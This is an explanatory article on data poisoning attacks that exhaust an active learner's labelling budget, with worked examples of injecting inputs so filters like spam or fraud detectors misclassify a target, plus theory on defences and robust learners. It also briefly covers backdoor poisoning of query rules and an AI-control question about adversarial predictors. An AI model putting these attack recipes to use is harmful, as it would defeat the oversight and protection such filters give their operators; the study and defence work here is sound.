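# Data poisoning attacks that exhaust an active learner's labelling budget

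## How an active learner spends its labels and how an attacker can use them up

In active learning, a machine learning system picks the inputs that a person will label, because labelling takes money and working hours while raw inputs are nearly free. The system is called an active learner, each request for one label is a query, and the number of queries it can make, in total or per period, is its labelling budget, B. Anyone who can send inputs to the learner can attempt a budget-exhaustion attack. The attacker submits many inputs, called injected inputs, that the learner will select for labelling, so that B runs out before the learner queries the target input, the one whose label the attacker wants to keep from it.

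Suppose a company's spam filter receives 20,000 messages a day and the staff have time to label 100. The filter sorts all 20,000 but gets true answers to train on for only those 100. Real systems also label only a small share of what they process. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) used data from the payments company Worldline, where investigators could check 100 cards a day while roughly 200,000 transactions came in.

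A spam filter can be far more accurate when it chooses which messages to have labelled than when the same number are picked at random. In *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, Sculley and Wachman (2007) ran filters over 75,419 messages. They scored each filter by the percentage of the time it would rank a legitimate message as more spam-like than a spam message, so lower is better. Their best filter scored 0.0144 with 1,000 labels it chose and 0.0103 with every message labelled. With 1,000 labels picked at random it scored 2.95, about 200 times worse than with those it chose. Few operators would give up this accuracy, and the attacker exploits the selectivity that produces it. In *Adversarial Active Learning*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) argued that security work needs active learning more than other fields do, because attackers keep changing their content,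 and that active learning brings its own vulnerabilities.

### Streams, pools and query rules

In stream-based learning, inputs arrive one by one and the learner decides at once whether to query each one. In pool-based learning, it ranks a stored collection and queries the highest-ranked inputs. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, compare the stream case to the secretary problem, in which a manager must hire or reject each applicant before meeting the next. Some systems combine the two approaches by collecting a batch, querying the best few inputs and moving on to the next batch, as the fraud system does daily. To use up the labelling budget, an attacker's injected inputs must come early in a stream or rank high in a pool.

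An active learner's query rule, which deep-learning papers call an acquisition function, decides which inputs it queries. The best-known rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the inputs the current model is least sure about. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* notes that it works with any classifier that gives both a class and a measure of certainty. Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, adapted it to a stream of email. The filter gives each message a number *p*, whose sign shows which side of the decision boundary the message is on and whose size grows with its distance from the boundary. One rule queries a message exactly when |*p*| is below a fixed threshold. Another queries with probability *b*/(*b* + |*p*|), where *b* is a setting, so a message at distance *b* has an even chance of being queried and a remote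 one has a small chance. Under both rules, the filter queries every message exactly on the boundary as long as labels remain.

The baseline rule in the fraud study selects the transactions with the highest estimated risk, because investigators want to catch fraud as well as train the model. Cacciarelli and Kulahci also list rules that favour inputs likely to change the model most, and rules that favour inputs unlike those already labelled.

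Querying by disagreement starts from a stricter principle, which *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) states as "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained". Suppose every message has a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the correct filter is some cut-off, with spam at or above it and legitimate mail below. The staff have labelled a message at 0 as legitimate and one at 1 as spam, so any cut-off in between still fits. The version space is the set of hypotheses consistent with all labels seen so far. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which those hypotheses give different labels, here everything between 0 and 1. If a message at 0.7 turns out to be spam, all cut-offs above 0.7 are ruled out, and the learner has no reason to query anything scoring higher.

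The standard algorithm of this type is CAL, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994. Heinzler (2025) describes the stream version in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*. The learner queries each input in the disagreement region, discards every hypothesis that the label contradicts, and stops after its last permitted query.

### After the last label

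Systems differ in how they handle a message that arrives after the budget runs out. *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling* (2023) gives a general procedure in which the learner queries only if some budget remains and the prediction is uncertain enough. Once the budget B reaches zero, the model predicts without querying, however uncertain the prediction is.

CAL returns any hypothesis left in the version space. Its prediction for an input still in the disagreement region is arbitrary, because some of the remaining hypotheses classify that input as spam and others don't.

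In the spam-filtering task set by the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC, 2007), a filter that requested a label after using up its allowance could either skip training on that message or train on its own prediction as if it were the true label. Training on its own prediction can make an error persist, because a spam message that was wrongly let through becomes a training example for letting similar messages through.

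In the fraud study, investigators check only the transactions selected that day. The most accurate strategy that Carcillo and colleagues tested also took 1,000 random transactions a day and labelled them genuine without checking. These labels are usually correct, since only about 0.2% of transactions are fraudulent, and adding them raised the precision of the daily alerts by 5.84%. Any particular fraud has only about a 1 in 200 chance of landing in that random sample, but if it does, the system trains on it as a genuine transaction.

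A learner may also abstain, or decline to predict the label. Heinzler notes that in medicine or self-driving cars, an "I don't know" is preferable to a wrong prediction made with low certainty. A spam filter might abstain by holding a message in quarantine, which doesn't help an attacker who wants spam delivered but does help one who wants to delay somebody else's legitimate message.

### What the attacker may know

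An attacker who knows the query rule knows what kind of input to inject. Against uncertainty sampling, the attacker would send borderline messages, but if the system queries the highest-risk items, they would send blatant ones, which are easier to write but may be more expensive to send if each one gets a card blocked.

An attacker who knows the current model can tell where the borderline is. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a critical review, describes an earlier attack on active learners which assumed that the attacker could estimate the decision rule perfectly after every round, knew the query rule, and knew the true joint distribution of inputs and labels. The review calls the last assumption "wholly unrealistic" and adds that estimating the decision rule may take a lot of probing between rounds. That attack aimed to make the classifier less accurate. Exhausting the labelling budget plausibly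 requires less knowledge, because an injected input only has to fall inside the band that the learner queries, not push the boundary in a chosen direction.

Theoretical work often assumes a stronger attacker. In the pool-based setting of *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), the adversary effectively knows which queries the learner will make. An adversary that has corrupted a fraction η of the *m* examples can make the learner's first η*m* queries all fall on corrupted ones. The paper's theorems bound how many queries a reliable learner makes and do not cover a learner that runs out of budget. But it follows from this attack that if the budget B is no larger than η*m*, the learner may never query a clean example.

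The remaining budget is harder for an outsider to see. The TREC software gave the filter a count of its remaining labels, but someone sending email cannot see such a count. An attacker who does not know it will mostly just send more messages than necessary, which does not harm the attack.

The attacker often controls when the target arrives. A spammer with one important message can send the flood at nine in the morning and the message at noon. When the target belongs to someone else, the attacker must keep the budget drained until the target arrives. In Heinzler's model, the adversary has no such foresight and chooses in each round whether to inject before seeing the ordinary input that would otherwise arrive.

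### Four conditions for success

A budget-exhaustion attack works when all of these hold:

1. The learner queries the injected inputs.
2. Their labels do not reveal the target's label.
3. The target arrives, or ranks, after the budget is spent.
4. The learner's fallback on the target is wrong or harmful.

The attacker needs messages that the filter will query but whose labels won't help it classify the target, and these goals conflict. Near-copies of the target easily get queried, since whatever makes the filter unsure about the target also makes it unsure about the copies. But a few labels on the copies teach the filter how to classify the target. Borderline messages on unrelated subjects are safer for the attacker, and they have to differ from one another. If a hundred messages come from one template, the filter stops being unsure about them after the staff have labelled the first few.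 The number of injected inputs needed depends on what the learner can infer from one label about the next input.

An attacker can exhaust the labelling budget without supplying every query, because ordinary borderline messages use up labels too. Sculley and Wachman's best filter used its whole quota of 1,000 labels when nobody was attacking it. The captured share, which is the fraction of the learner's queries spent on injected inputs, can therefore stay well below 100%.

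The budget doesn't have to reach zero either. Their filters queried any message whose score had an absolute value below 0.8 while at least 50 labels remained, and only those below 0.2 after that, to save some labels for hard cases late in the stream. Once 951 labels were gone, the filters no longer queried a message at 0.5. The learner in *Evolving Multi-Label Fuzzy Classifier* (2022) also adjusts its selection thresholds as its budget runs low, to spread its queries more evenly. An attacker can exploit rules like these by using up just enough labels to make the learner query less.

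Under Sculley's fixed-threshold rule, a filter that is confidently wrong about a message never queries it, however large the labelling budget. Exhausting the budget therefore helps an attacker only with inputs that the learner would otherwise have queried.

The harm from one missed label varies widely. One spam message in an inbox is a nuisance, but other mistakes can't be undone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can make only limited queries to a mentor when some mistakes are irreparable. *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control*, an essay on AI alignment, poses a version with 100,000 questions a day, of which a human has time to answer exactly one, and the day goes badly if even one prediction is unacceptable.

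The essay treats the predictor's errors as adversarial, so the adversary is part of the learner rather than someone sending it inputs. A reply, *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, proposes asking the human only when predictors with good records disagree, then scoring each predictor against the human's answer. A malicious predictor that triggers a query by predicting badly lowers its own score. This defence doesn't directly apply to someone who only submits puzzling inputs, because they have no score to lose.

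### Why correct labels do not protect the learner

In a clean-label attack, every injected input receives its correct label. The attack can still harm the learner, even though the learner gains true information, because the attacker chooses which information it gains.

The proof that CAL needs few labels assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, a limited number of labels halves the disagreement region, and a modest number of halvings brings the error down to any desired level. In the suspicion-score example, if ordinary messages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each queried label removes on average at least a quarter of the undecided stretch. After 20 labels, less than 1% of the original stretch is left on average.

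Suppose the true cut-off is 0.4 and the target is a spam message scoring 0.5. The attacker sends 100 spam messages scoring 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and so on down to 0.900. Each one scores just below the lowest known spam, so it lies in the disagreement region and the filter queries it. The staff correctly label each one as spam. After 100 labels, the filter has ruled out only the cut-offs above 0.900, and the target is still in the disagreement region. If the filter then uses a cut-off of 0.7, which fits every label it has, the target goes to the inbox.

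The attack depends on the order of the messages. If the message at 0.900 had come first, the filter could have deduced the labels of the other 99. A pool-based learner that always queries the middle of the undecided stretch would have queried the target first, so the attack would have failed with the same 100 messages.

Heinzler's thesis studies clean-label adversaries of this type and shows why the usual statistical guarantees no longer apply when an adversary chooses part of the data. But her learner receives the true label after every prediction, so it has no labelling budget to exhaust. Her results concern wrong predictions and needless abstentions.

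Most other poisoning attacks do their damage through the labels or the training that follows. Some plant wrong labels, and according to *Adversarial Learning*, possible mislabelling by the annotator was crucial to the earlier attack on active learners. Others shift the decision boundary, sometimes without any false labels. The same review describes an attack on a spam filter that used spam containing words from ordinary mail. Although this spam was correctly labelled and made up as little as 5% of the training data, it caused the filter to block huge amounts of legitimate email.

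Backdoor attacks train the model to misbehave when an input contains a hidden trigger. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) optimised poisoned inputs to look uncertain so that the query rule would select them, and reached success rates of up to 94%. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher also set out to manipulate the labelling itself. Both papers are relevant to budget exhaustion only because they deal with an attacker's ability to get chosen inputs queried. A budget-exhaustion attack needs nothing more than that, and it works best when the labels are correct but give the learner no information about the target.

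## How many inputs the attack needs

In a stream, the attacker needs one injected input for each label the learner has left, if every injected input makes the learner request a label. If the labelling budget B is 100 and clean inputs use 30 labels before the target arrives, 70 injected inputs use up the rest.

In a pool with fixed scores, the attacker has to push the target out of the top B places. A target that ranks *r* among the clean inputs needs B − *r* + 1 injected inputs above it. With B = 100 and a target in 40th place, 61 injected inputs move it down to 101st. In both the stream and the pool, the number needed is B minus the number of labels that clean inputs take ahead of the target, which in the pool is *r* − 1. If *r* is larger than B, the attacker needs no injected inputs.

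Most learners retrain as labels come in, which changes the inputs' scores. Labels on some injected inputs may make the model more confident about the others and lower their ranking, so the attacker needs more of them. The target's own score may also drop, which reduces the number needed. If the learner retrains between batches, the target has another chance of being queried in each batch. Suppose the learner queries 100 inputs a day for five days, the target stays in the pool, and 39 new clean inputs outrank it every day. The attacker then needs 61 new inputs a day, or 305 in all, and each day's inputs have to score highly under a model already trained on the previous day's labels.

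So the counting is easy, and the hard part is the proviso that the attacker can keep finding inputs that the learner will query.

### A worked example

A learner is looking for a threshold between 0 and 1. It labels an input 1 if the input is at or above the threshold, and 0 otherwise. It queries any input in the disagreement region, and its labelling budget is B = 20. The true threshold is 0.48 and the target is 0.50, so the target's correct label is 1.

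In a clean stream with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner queries an input only if it is closer to the true threshold than every earlier input on the same side. Among the first *t* inputs, one on each side is the closest, and the latest input is one of these two with probability about 2/*t*. Summing this over 1,000 inputs, with a small correction for early rounds when one side may still be empty, gives an average of 13.6 queries, so the learner usually has labels left at the end. It can also almost certainly deduce the target's label, because the chance that none of the 1,000 inputs lands between 0.48 and 0.50 is about two in a billion.

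Now the attacker sends 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.20 before any other inputs arrive. This is the attack from the spam example, started from the other end of the range, so the learner again queries every input. The correct label is 0 every time, and each label rules out only another hundredth of the original range. The 20 labels use up the budget, and every threshold above 0.20 still fits them. Thresholds between 0.20 and 0.50 would label the target 1, and those between 0.50 and 1 would label it 0. The second range is longer, 0.50 against 0.30, so a majority vote of the remaining thresholds wrongly labels the target 0.

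In this example, the attacker has to inject inputs from the low end of the range. If the injected inputs had been 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.80, the learner would still have spent 20 labels, but the thresholds up to 0.80 would remain, and most of those label 0.50 correctly. The attacker doesn't need to know the true threshold, only that it is above 0.20.

Clean inputs that arrive during the attack interfere with it. If one arrives at 0.30 after the fifth injected input, its label rules out every threshold up to 0.30, and the learner can deduce the labels of the next 15 inputs the attacker planned to send. The attacker can continue from 0.301, because there is always another number between the highest input known to be labelled 0 and the true threshold. But each clean input also has a 2% chance of landing between 0.48 and 0.50 and settling the target for good, so the attacker has a reason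 to act quickly.

### Refusing queries that teach little

The attack works because a nearly useless label takes up as much of the learner's budget as a good one. One repair is for the learner to query an input only if each possible answer would remove at least a third of the version space. The learner then ignores all 20 injected inputs, since a label of 0 on even the highest of them, 0.20, would remove only a fifth. Whatever inputs the attacker injects instead, each query leaves at most two-thirds of the version space, so ten queries leave an interval no longer than (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. That is too short to contain both 0.48 and 0.50, so ten queries, half the budget, are enough to settle the target.

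Unfortunately, the learner now skips inputs it has less doubt about, and the attacker can make the target one of them by injecting a single input at 0.34. The learner queries that input, gets a 0, and keeps the thresholds above 0.34. Only 24% of those are at or below 0.50. A label of 0 on the target would remove just that 24%, less than the third needed for a query, so the learner doesn't query the target, and the majority vote labels it 0. The attacker has caused the same mistake with one input instead of 20, and the learner still has 19 labels left.

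A milder rule has the same problem. To guarantee settling this target within 20 queries, the learner must ignore any input for which one answer would remove less than about 18% of the version space. The attacker can then inject a slightly higher input, such as 0.40. The learner queries it, because either answer would remove at least 40%, and gets a 0. Only about 17% of the remaining thresholds are at or below 0.50, so the learner again doesn't query the target, and the majority vote labels it 0.

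Requiring more from each label limits how many nearly useless labels the attacker can make the learner request, but it also determines how much uncertainty the learner leaves unresolved. At 18% or a third, the attack works without exhausting the budget. These one-input attacks require better information than the flood, because the attacker must know that 0.34 or 0.40 is below the threshold, not just that 0.20 is.

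### The longest sequence an attacker can force

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied essentially how large B must be to make exhaustion impossible. In their KWIK framework, named after the paper's title, *Knows What It Knows*, an adversary picks the true hypothesis from a known class and then picks every input. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction, which must be accurate, or answers "I don't know" and sees the label. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound whatever the adversary does. If each such answer is a query, a KWIK bound is a labelling budget that no attacker can exhaust.

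For a finite class H with noise-free labels, the bound is |H| − 1, and a learner that queries the whole disagreement region achieves it. At least two remaining hypotheses disagree about each queried input, so any label rules out at least one of them. After |H| − 1 queries, only one hypothesis is left and the learner stops querying. If the thresholds in the example could only be 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 1.00, there would be 101 hypotheses and 100 labels would always be enough.

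Often the learner can't do better than this without risking a mistake. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, shows that |H| − 1 is the true worst case if every group of two or more hypotheses has an input that splits off exactly one of them. Thresholds on a grid have this property, and an attacker who works upwards one step at a time splits them off one by one.

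Another example is a class in which exactly one of 2ⁿ possible inputs has a positive label. A learner that has to be certain may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, because each negative label rules out only one candidate. A learner that may guess can answer "negative" every time and make only one mistake. In most settings, avoiding the queries is well worth one mistake, but if the attacker's target is the positive input, that mistake is the one the attack is meant to cause.

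The size of the class can also exaggerate the danger. The eluder dimension is a sharper measure. Russo and Van Roy introduced it, and Li, Foster and colleagues analysed it for yes/no labels in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021). Let *f* be the true hypothesis. The eluder dimension at *f* is the largest *m* for which there are inputs x₁, …, xₘ and rival hypotheses g₁, …, gₘ such that each gᵢ agrees with *f* on all the inputs before xᵢ and disagrees with it on xᵢ. The learner has to query each xᵢ because gᵢ fits every label so far but would get the next one wrong.

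Suppose the learner queries every input in the disagreement region and receives correct labels, and no clean inputs interrupt the attacker's sequence. Then the attacker can exhaust the budget and leave the target unsettled if and only if there is such a sequence of B + 1 inputs ending with the target. In the worked example, the sequence is 0.01 to 0.20 followed by 0.50.

| Class of hypotheses | Number of hypotheses | Most queries an attacker can force |
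|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1,000 points | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| At most one positive among 1,000 points | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| Parity rules on 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Linear functions of *d* numbers, exact values observed | infinite | *d* |
| Thresholds on [0,1] | infinite | no limit |
| Linear classifiers | infinite | no limit |

A parity rule labels an input by whether an odd or even number of chosen bits are on. There are over a million such rules on 20 bits, yet 20 labels are always enough, because any further input is a combination of the earlier ones, so the learner can work out its label from theirs.

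The same reasoning applies to linear functions. If the learner observes the exact value of a weighted sum of *d* numbers, it can compute the answer for any input that is a linear combination of inputs it has already queried, so it needs at most *d* queries. With a linear classifier, the learner sees only whether the weighted sum is above or below the boundary, and an attacker can force queries without limit. In the worked example, the attack would have ended with the first label if the annotator could have reported how far 0.01 fell short of the threshold.

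For yes/no labels, the unlimited case is the usual one, because most classes people use in practice are infinite. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) proves that a class has an infinite eluder sequence exactly when the class is infinite. So for any finite budget, there is a true hypothesis and a sequence of correctly labelled inputs that exhausts it. In a real system, rounding and the difficulty of writing messages with precisely chosen scores will eventually stop the attacker, but probably not within 20 labels.

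All this assumes that the attacker controls the order of the inputs. A pool-based learner chooses its own order, and the star number then takes the place of the eluder dimension. Its definition is the same except that each rival has to agree with *f* on all the other inputs in the set, including later ones. For thresholds on *n* points, the eluder dimension is *n* and the star number is 2. A learner that always queries the middle of the undecided inputs halves them each time, so 20 labels settle every input in a pool of up to 1,048,575. The attacker would have to inject about a million inputs to use up 20 labels, which took only 20 inputs in the stream. But choosing the order doesn't help with the class with at most one positive, where the star number is also *n*. If the learner can't tell the candidates apart, it has to query them one by one.

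### Noisy labels

So far a second copy of an input has been useless to the attacker, because the learner already has its label. Copies become useful when annotators disagree. Li, Littman and Walsh considered a single input whose label comes from tossing a biased coin. The learner can estimate the bias to within ε with probability 1 − δ from ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) labels, which is 185 labels for an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence. With noise, their bound for linear functions also grows from *d* to roughly *d*³/ε⁴.

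The most relevant result for a learner with noisy labels comes from Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*. An adversary chooses the inputs, and the label of each queried input is random, with probabilities that depend on the input. The margin of an input is the probability of its likeliest label minus that of the runner-up. If 90% of annotators would call a message spam, its margin is 0.8, and if they would split evenly, it is 0. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm makes at most

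L(ε) + R × E(ε) / ε²

queries, for whichever ε makes this smallest. L(ε) is the number of rounds in which the margin is ε or less. E(ε) is a version of the eluder dimension that ignores differences smaller than about ε. R measures how much worse the learner's method of fitting scores does than the best fit in hindsight, and for a finite class it is about the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

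The attacker has little control over R or E(ε), which depend on the hypothesis class and the fitting method, but can raise L(ε) because it counts inputs, which the attacker supplies. Each evenly split message adds one to L(ε) for every ε, so no choice of ε avoids the increase.

The query rule shows that the learner really does make as many queries as the large upper bound allows, which the bound alone doesn't prove. With two labels, the model gives each input a score whose sign is the predicted label and whose size is the estimated margin. The learner also computes Δ, the largest possible difference between this score and that of another model that fits the past labels about as well. It queries whenever the score is within Δ of zero, since the sign might then be wrong. The proof shows that, with high probability, the true score is always within Δ of the learner's score. An evenly split input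 has a true score of zero, so the learner's score is within Δ of zero and the learner queries the input.

A single message that divides the staff evenly exhausts a budget of B labels if the attacker sends it B times, because the learner queries the thousandth copy as readily as the first. This holds even if the hypothesis class is small and its eluder dimension is tiny. The attacker's difficulty is finding a message that is ambiguous to people and not just to the filter. If the staff split 60 to 40 on a message, its margin is 0.2, and the learner will eventually stop querying copies of it.

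The learner gains almost nothing from these queries, because on an evenly split input even someone who knew all the probabilities would be wrong half the time. The proof by Sekhari and colleagues suggests a fix. The learner makes at most about R × E(ε)/ε² queries while Δ is above ε/3, whatever the margins are. If it stopped querying inputs once their Δ fell below ε/3, it would therefore have a query limit that ambiguous inputs couldn't raise. Any mistakes it made without querying would be on inputs with true margins below ε. That seems a good trade for a spam filter, but the learner would no longer request labels for the closest calls, and the attacker may have picked the target because it is a close call.

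When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a variant of the algorithm replaces the eluder dimension with the disagreement coefficient, which measures how much of the input distribution hypotheses close to the truth still disagree about. The disagreement coefficient is never larger than the eluder dimension. The low-margin term remains, but it then reflects how often ambiguous inputs occur naturally.

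### Trading mistakes for queries

A learner that can tolerate some wrong predictions needs far fewer labels than one that has to be certain. Suppose a message is spam if it contains every word on an unknown list drawn from *n* candidate words. According to Li, Littman and Walsh, a learner that guesses when unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while one that never guesses may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) queries. With 40 candidate words, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may need about a million queries.

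Between these extremes, Sayedi and colleagues bounded the number of queries a learner needs if it may make a few mistakes. With one mistake allowed, the learner groups the hypotheses in the version space by the label they give each input. It queries if the smaller group has at least √|H| hypotheses, and otherwise predicts the larger group's label. Each query before the first mistake removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| such queries. A mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and the learner then queries every input on which they disagree. The total is at most 2√|H|, so for 10,000 hypotheses the learner needs at most 200 queries instead of 9,999. If it may make *k* mistakes, the bound is (*k* + 1)|H|^(1/(*k*+1)), which is 40 queries for three mistakes.

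*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the exact optimum for deterministic learners. Its measure is the largest number of rounds in which an adversary can force either a mistake or a don't-know from a learner that may make at most *k* mistakes.

An active learner can't adopt these methods unchanged, because both papers assume that the correct label appears after every round, including rounds in which the learner guessed. An active learner gets labels only for the inputs it queries. In the worked example, the learner using the one-third rule predicts 0 for 0.50 without querying it. If it then received the correct label, 1, it would discard 76% of its remaining thresholds and never make that mistake again. Without that label, it will be wrong every time the attacker sends 0.50, as long as no other input draws a useful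 query.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) analyses the harder case, in which the learner sees a label only when it declines to predict. When the hypotheses that fit the labels so far disagree on an input, the learner queries it with a fixed probability and otherwise predicts with one of those hypotheses. Over T rounds against an adaptive adversary, it makes about T^μ mistakes and about T^(1−μ) more queries than the best hypothesis that never errs, for any μ above 0 and up to 1. No learner can improve both exponents at once.

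The number of mistakes times the number of extra queries is about T, ignoring logarithms and the number of hypotheses. Over T = 10,000 rounds, a learner that makes 100 extra queries makes about 100 mistakes, and one that makes 20 extra queries makes about 500. This adversary may also choose labels that no single predictor in the class fits perfectly, so the task is somewhat easier for a learner that receives only correct labels from one true threshold. But a tight budget can increase errors even without an attack. Sekhari and colleagues constructed a class of √T hypotheses for which any learner that makes fewer than √T queries will, in expectation, make at least √T more errors than the best predictor on some fixed distribution of inputs.

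Two papers cover the setting of Heinzler's thesis, in which the learner may abstain on injected inputs for free. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that if the learner doesn't know the distribution of clean inputs, an attacker can force its mistakes plus its abstentions on clean inputs up to the order of √T, even for a very simple class. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) establishes the full trade-off when the attacker fixes its inputs in advance, which is about T^α mistakes against *d*T^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs, where *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is.

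Neither result limits the number of queries an attacker can force, because each abstention on an injected input would use up one of an active learner's labels. However, the lower-bound proof relies on the same trick as the threshold attack. Edelman and Goel divide the stream into about √T blocks, only one of which is genuine, and arrange the labels so that what the learner learns in one block is useless in the next. The learner can't tell which block is genuine, so it keeps making mistakes or abstaining without improving.

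These trade-offs all count errors over the whole stream, but an attacker with one target needs only one error. Edelman and Goel note that if an attacker uses many injected inputs to target a single clean one, the learner's total error can stay low, because misclassifying that one input hardly affects it. A learner could make 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, as good as the theory allows, and still misclassify the target.

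## Guarantees when only part of the data is hostile

A real attacker usually supplies only some of the inputs, while honest ones keep arriving. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma study a learner with a pool of *m* inputs, of which the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η. With *m* = 10,000 and η = 1%, that is up to 100 inputs. The attacker knows the target in advance, chooses which inputs to replace, and can give the replacements false labels. The learner must abstain unless it can guarantee that its prediction is correct as long as the attacker stays within the 1%.

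If the attacker can predict the learner's queries, the first η*m* may all fall on corrupted inputs, so no guarantee is possible unless the labelling budget B is larger than η*m*. The attacker's share of the inputs must therefore be smaller than the share the learner can label. For the spam filter that labels 100 of 20,000 messages a day, the limit is 0.5%, which an attacker reaches by sending 100 messages a day. For the card-fraud system that Carcillo and colleagues studied, the limit is about 0.05%.

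### An algorithm that tolerates false labels

The algorithm of Balcan and colleagues has four steps:

1. Start with every hypothesis in the class.
2. Take the inputs in order, and query one only if the remaining hypotheses disagree about its label.
3. After each query, discard any hypothesis that contradicts more than η*m* of the labels obtained so far.
4. At the end, predict a label wherever all remaining hypotheses agree, and abstain elsewhere.

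This is CAL with a more lenient third step, since CAL discards a hypothesis at the first contradiction. The true hypothesis contradicts only false labels, of which there are at most η*m*, so the learner never discards it. At every stage, therefore, any label on which all the remaining hypotheses agree is correct. If the labelling budget ran out early and the learner abstained wherever hypotheses still disagreed, it would make no mistakes, and the attacker could only force it to abstain on the target.

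When the original inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the number of queries is, with high probability, at most of the order of

θη*m* + θ*d*

apart from logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold labels a lower input 1 and a higher one 0.

The remaining symbol, θ, is the disagreement coefficient. Its definition uses all hypotheses that differ from the truth on at most a fraction *r* of inputs. The fraction of inputs on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree is divided by *r*, and θ is the largest value of this ratio over all *r* above 4η. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, thresholds within *r* of the truth disagree on a stretch of length *r* on each side of it, so θ = 2. For linear classifiers with inputs spread evenly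 over a ball in *d* dimensions, θ is at most π√*d*.

### The two costs of corruption

The attacker uses up the labelling budget directly through queries on corrupted inputs, of which there are at most η*m* = 100. It also does so indirectly, because a learner that must tolerate 100 false labels needs more queries on honest inputs before it can rule anything out.

The indirect increase in queries is much larger in the threshold example, where the true threshold is 0.48. With η = 0, the learner queries an input only if it is the closest so far on its side of the threshold, which happens about 18 times in 10,000 inputs. With η = 1%, the learner rules out a wrong threshold only after 101 labels contradict it. Even if nobody attacks, it therefore queries every input among the 101 closest so far on its side, about 990 on average.

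An attack raises the number further, because an attacker who replaces 100 honest inputs next to the true threshold can stop the learner from ruling out a wrong threshold that 200 of the original inputs would have contradicted. Repeating the count with the 201 closest inputs on each side gives an average of at most 1,700 queries on honest inputs, and the 100 corrupted inputs bring the total to about 1,800. A labelling budget of 2,000 would almost certainly be enough against any attacker who controls 1% of this pool.

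The formula θη*m* + θ*d* gives only 202 here because it omits constants and logarithms, which matter more for richer classes. For linear classifiers in nine dimensions, the formula with logarithms included gives about 7,000, not counting an unstated constant, so the theorem may not guarantee any saving over labelling all 10,000 inputs.

Most of the 1,800 labels are needed only to protect against false labels. Suppose the attacker only adds 100 correctly labelled inputs to 10,000 honest ones. Correct labels can only shrink the version space, so they never make the learner query an honest input that it would otherwise have skipped. Plain CAL would need about 18 labels for the honest inputs and at most 100 for the injected ones, so this budget-exhaustion attack would use at most about 118 labels in total.

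False labels also do harm that no labelling budget can prevent. About 100 of the 10,000 inputs lie between 0.48 and 0.49. If the attacker relabels half of them to fit a threshold of 0.49, thresholds of 0.48 and 0.49 fit the data equally well, and no learner can tell which one is true. Balcan and colleagues show more generally that no learner with their guarantee can certify a prediction on an input if some hypothesis is wrong there but differs from the truth on at most 2η*m* of the original inputs. In the example, the attacker can force the learner to abstain on targets between about 0.46 and 0.50, even if it has every label in the pool.

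In *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson study an attacker who can change labels but not inputs. A burst of false labels at the start can make an ordinary disagreement-based learner permanently discard the best hypothesis, even if every later label is correct. Their algorithm keeps every hypothesis and queries each input with a probability that depends on how much worse the hypotheses that disagree on it seem to be than the best one.

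The extra queries grow roughly in proportion to the total corruption, and the learner doesn't need to know that total beforehand. By contrast, the learner that tolerates η*m* errors must be given η at the start and makes extra queries whether or not anyone attacks. But Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers only the average error rate, not any single target, and that rate may rise by something on the order of the corrupted fraction.

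### When the attacker can't predict the order

The learner can do better if it makes random choices that the attacker can't foresee. In a second theorem, Balcan and colleagues let the attacker corrupt the pool knowing everything in it and the target, but not the learner's random numbers. The learner draws inputs from the pool at random and passes them to a 2007 active learning algorithm by Dasgupta and colleagues that can handle imperfect labels.

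For each input drawn, that algorithm fits two hypotheses, one that labels the input 0 and one that labels it 1. Both must agree with the labels the algorithm has already inferred without querying. If one hypothesis makes clearly fewer errors than the other on the queried labels, the algorithm adopts that hypothesis's label for the input; otherwise, it queries the label.

With high probability over the random draws, the number of queries is of the order of

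θ*d* × ((η + ε)/ε)²

apart from logarithms, where ε is the extra error the learner accepts and θ now covers every *r* above η + ε. The size of the pool, *m*, has disappeared. In a pool of a million inputs with 1% corrupted, a predictable learner might have to spend 10,000 labels before reaching an honest input. The random learner needs no more queries for a million inputs than for 10,000, once the pool is large enough for the theorem to apply. For thresholds with η = ε = 1%, the bound with its logarithms is about 280, multiplied by an unstated constant.

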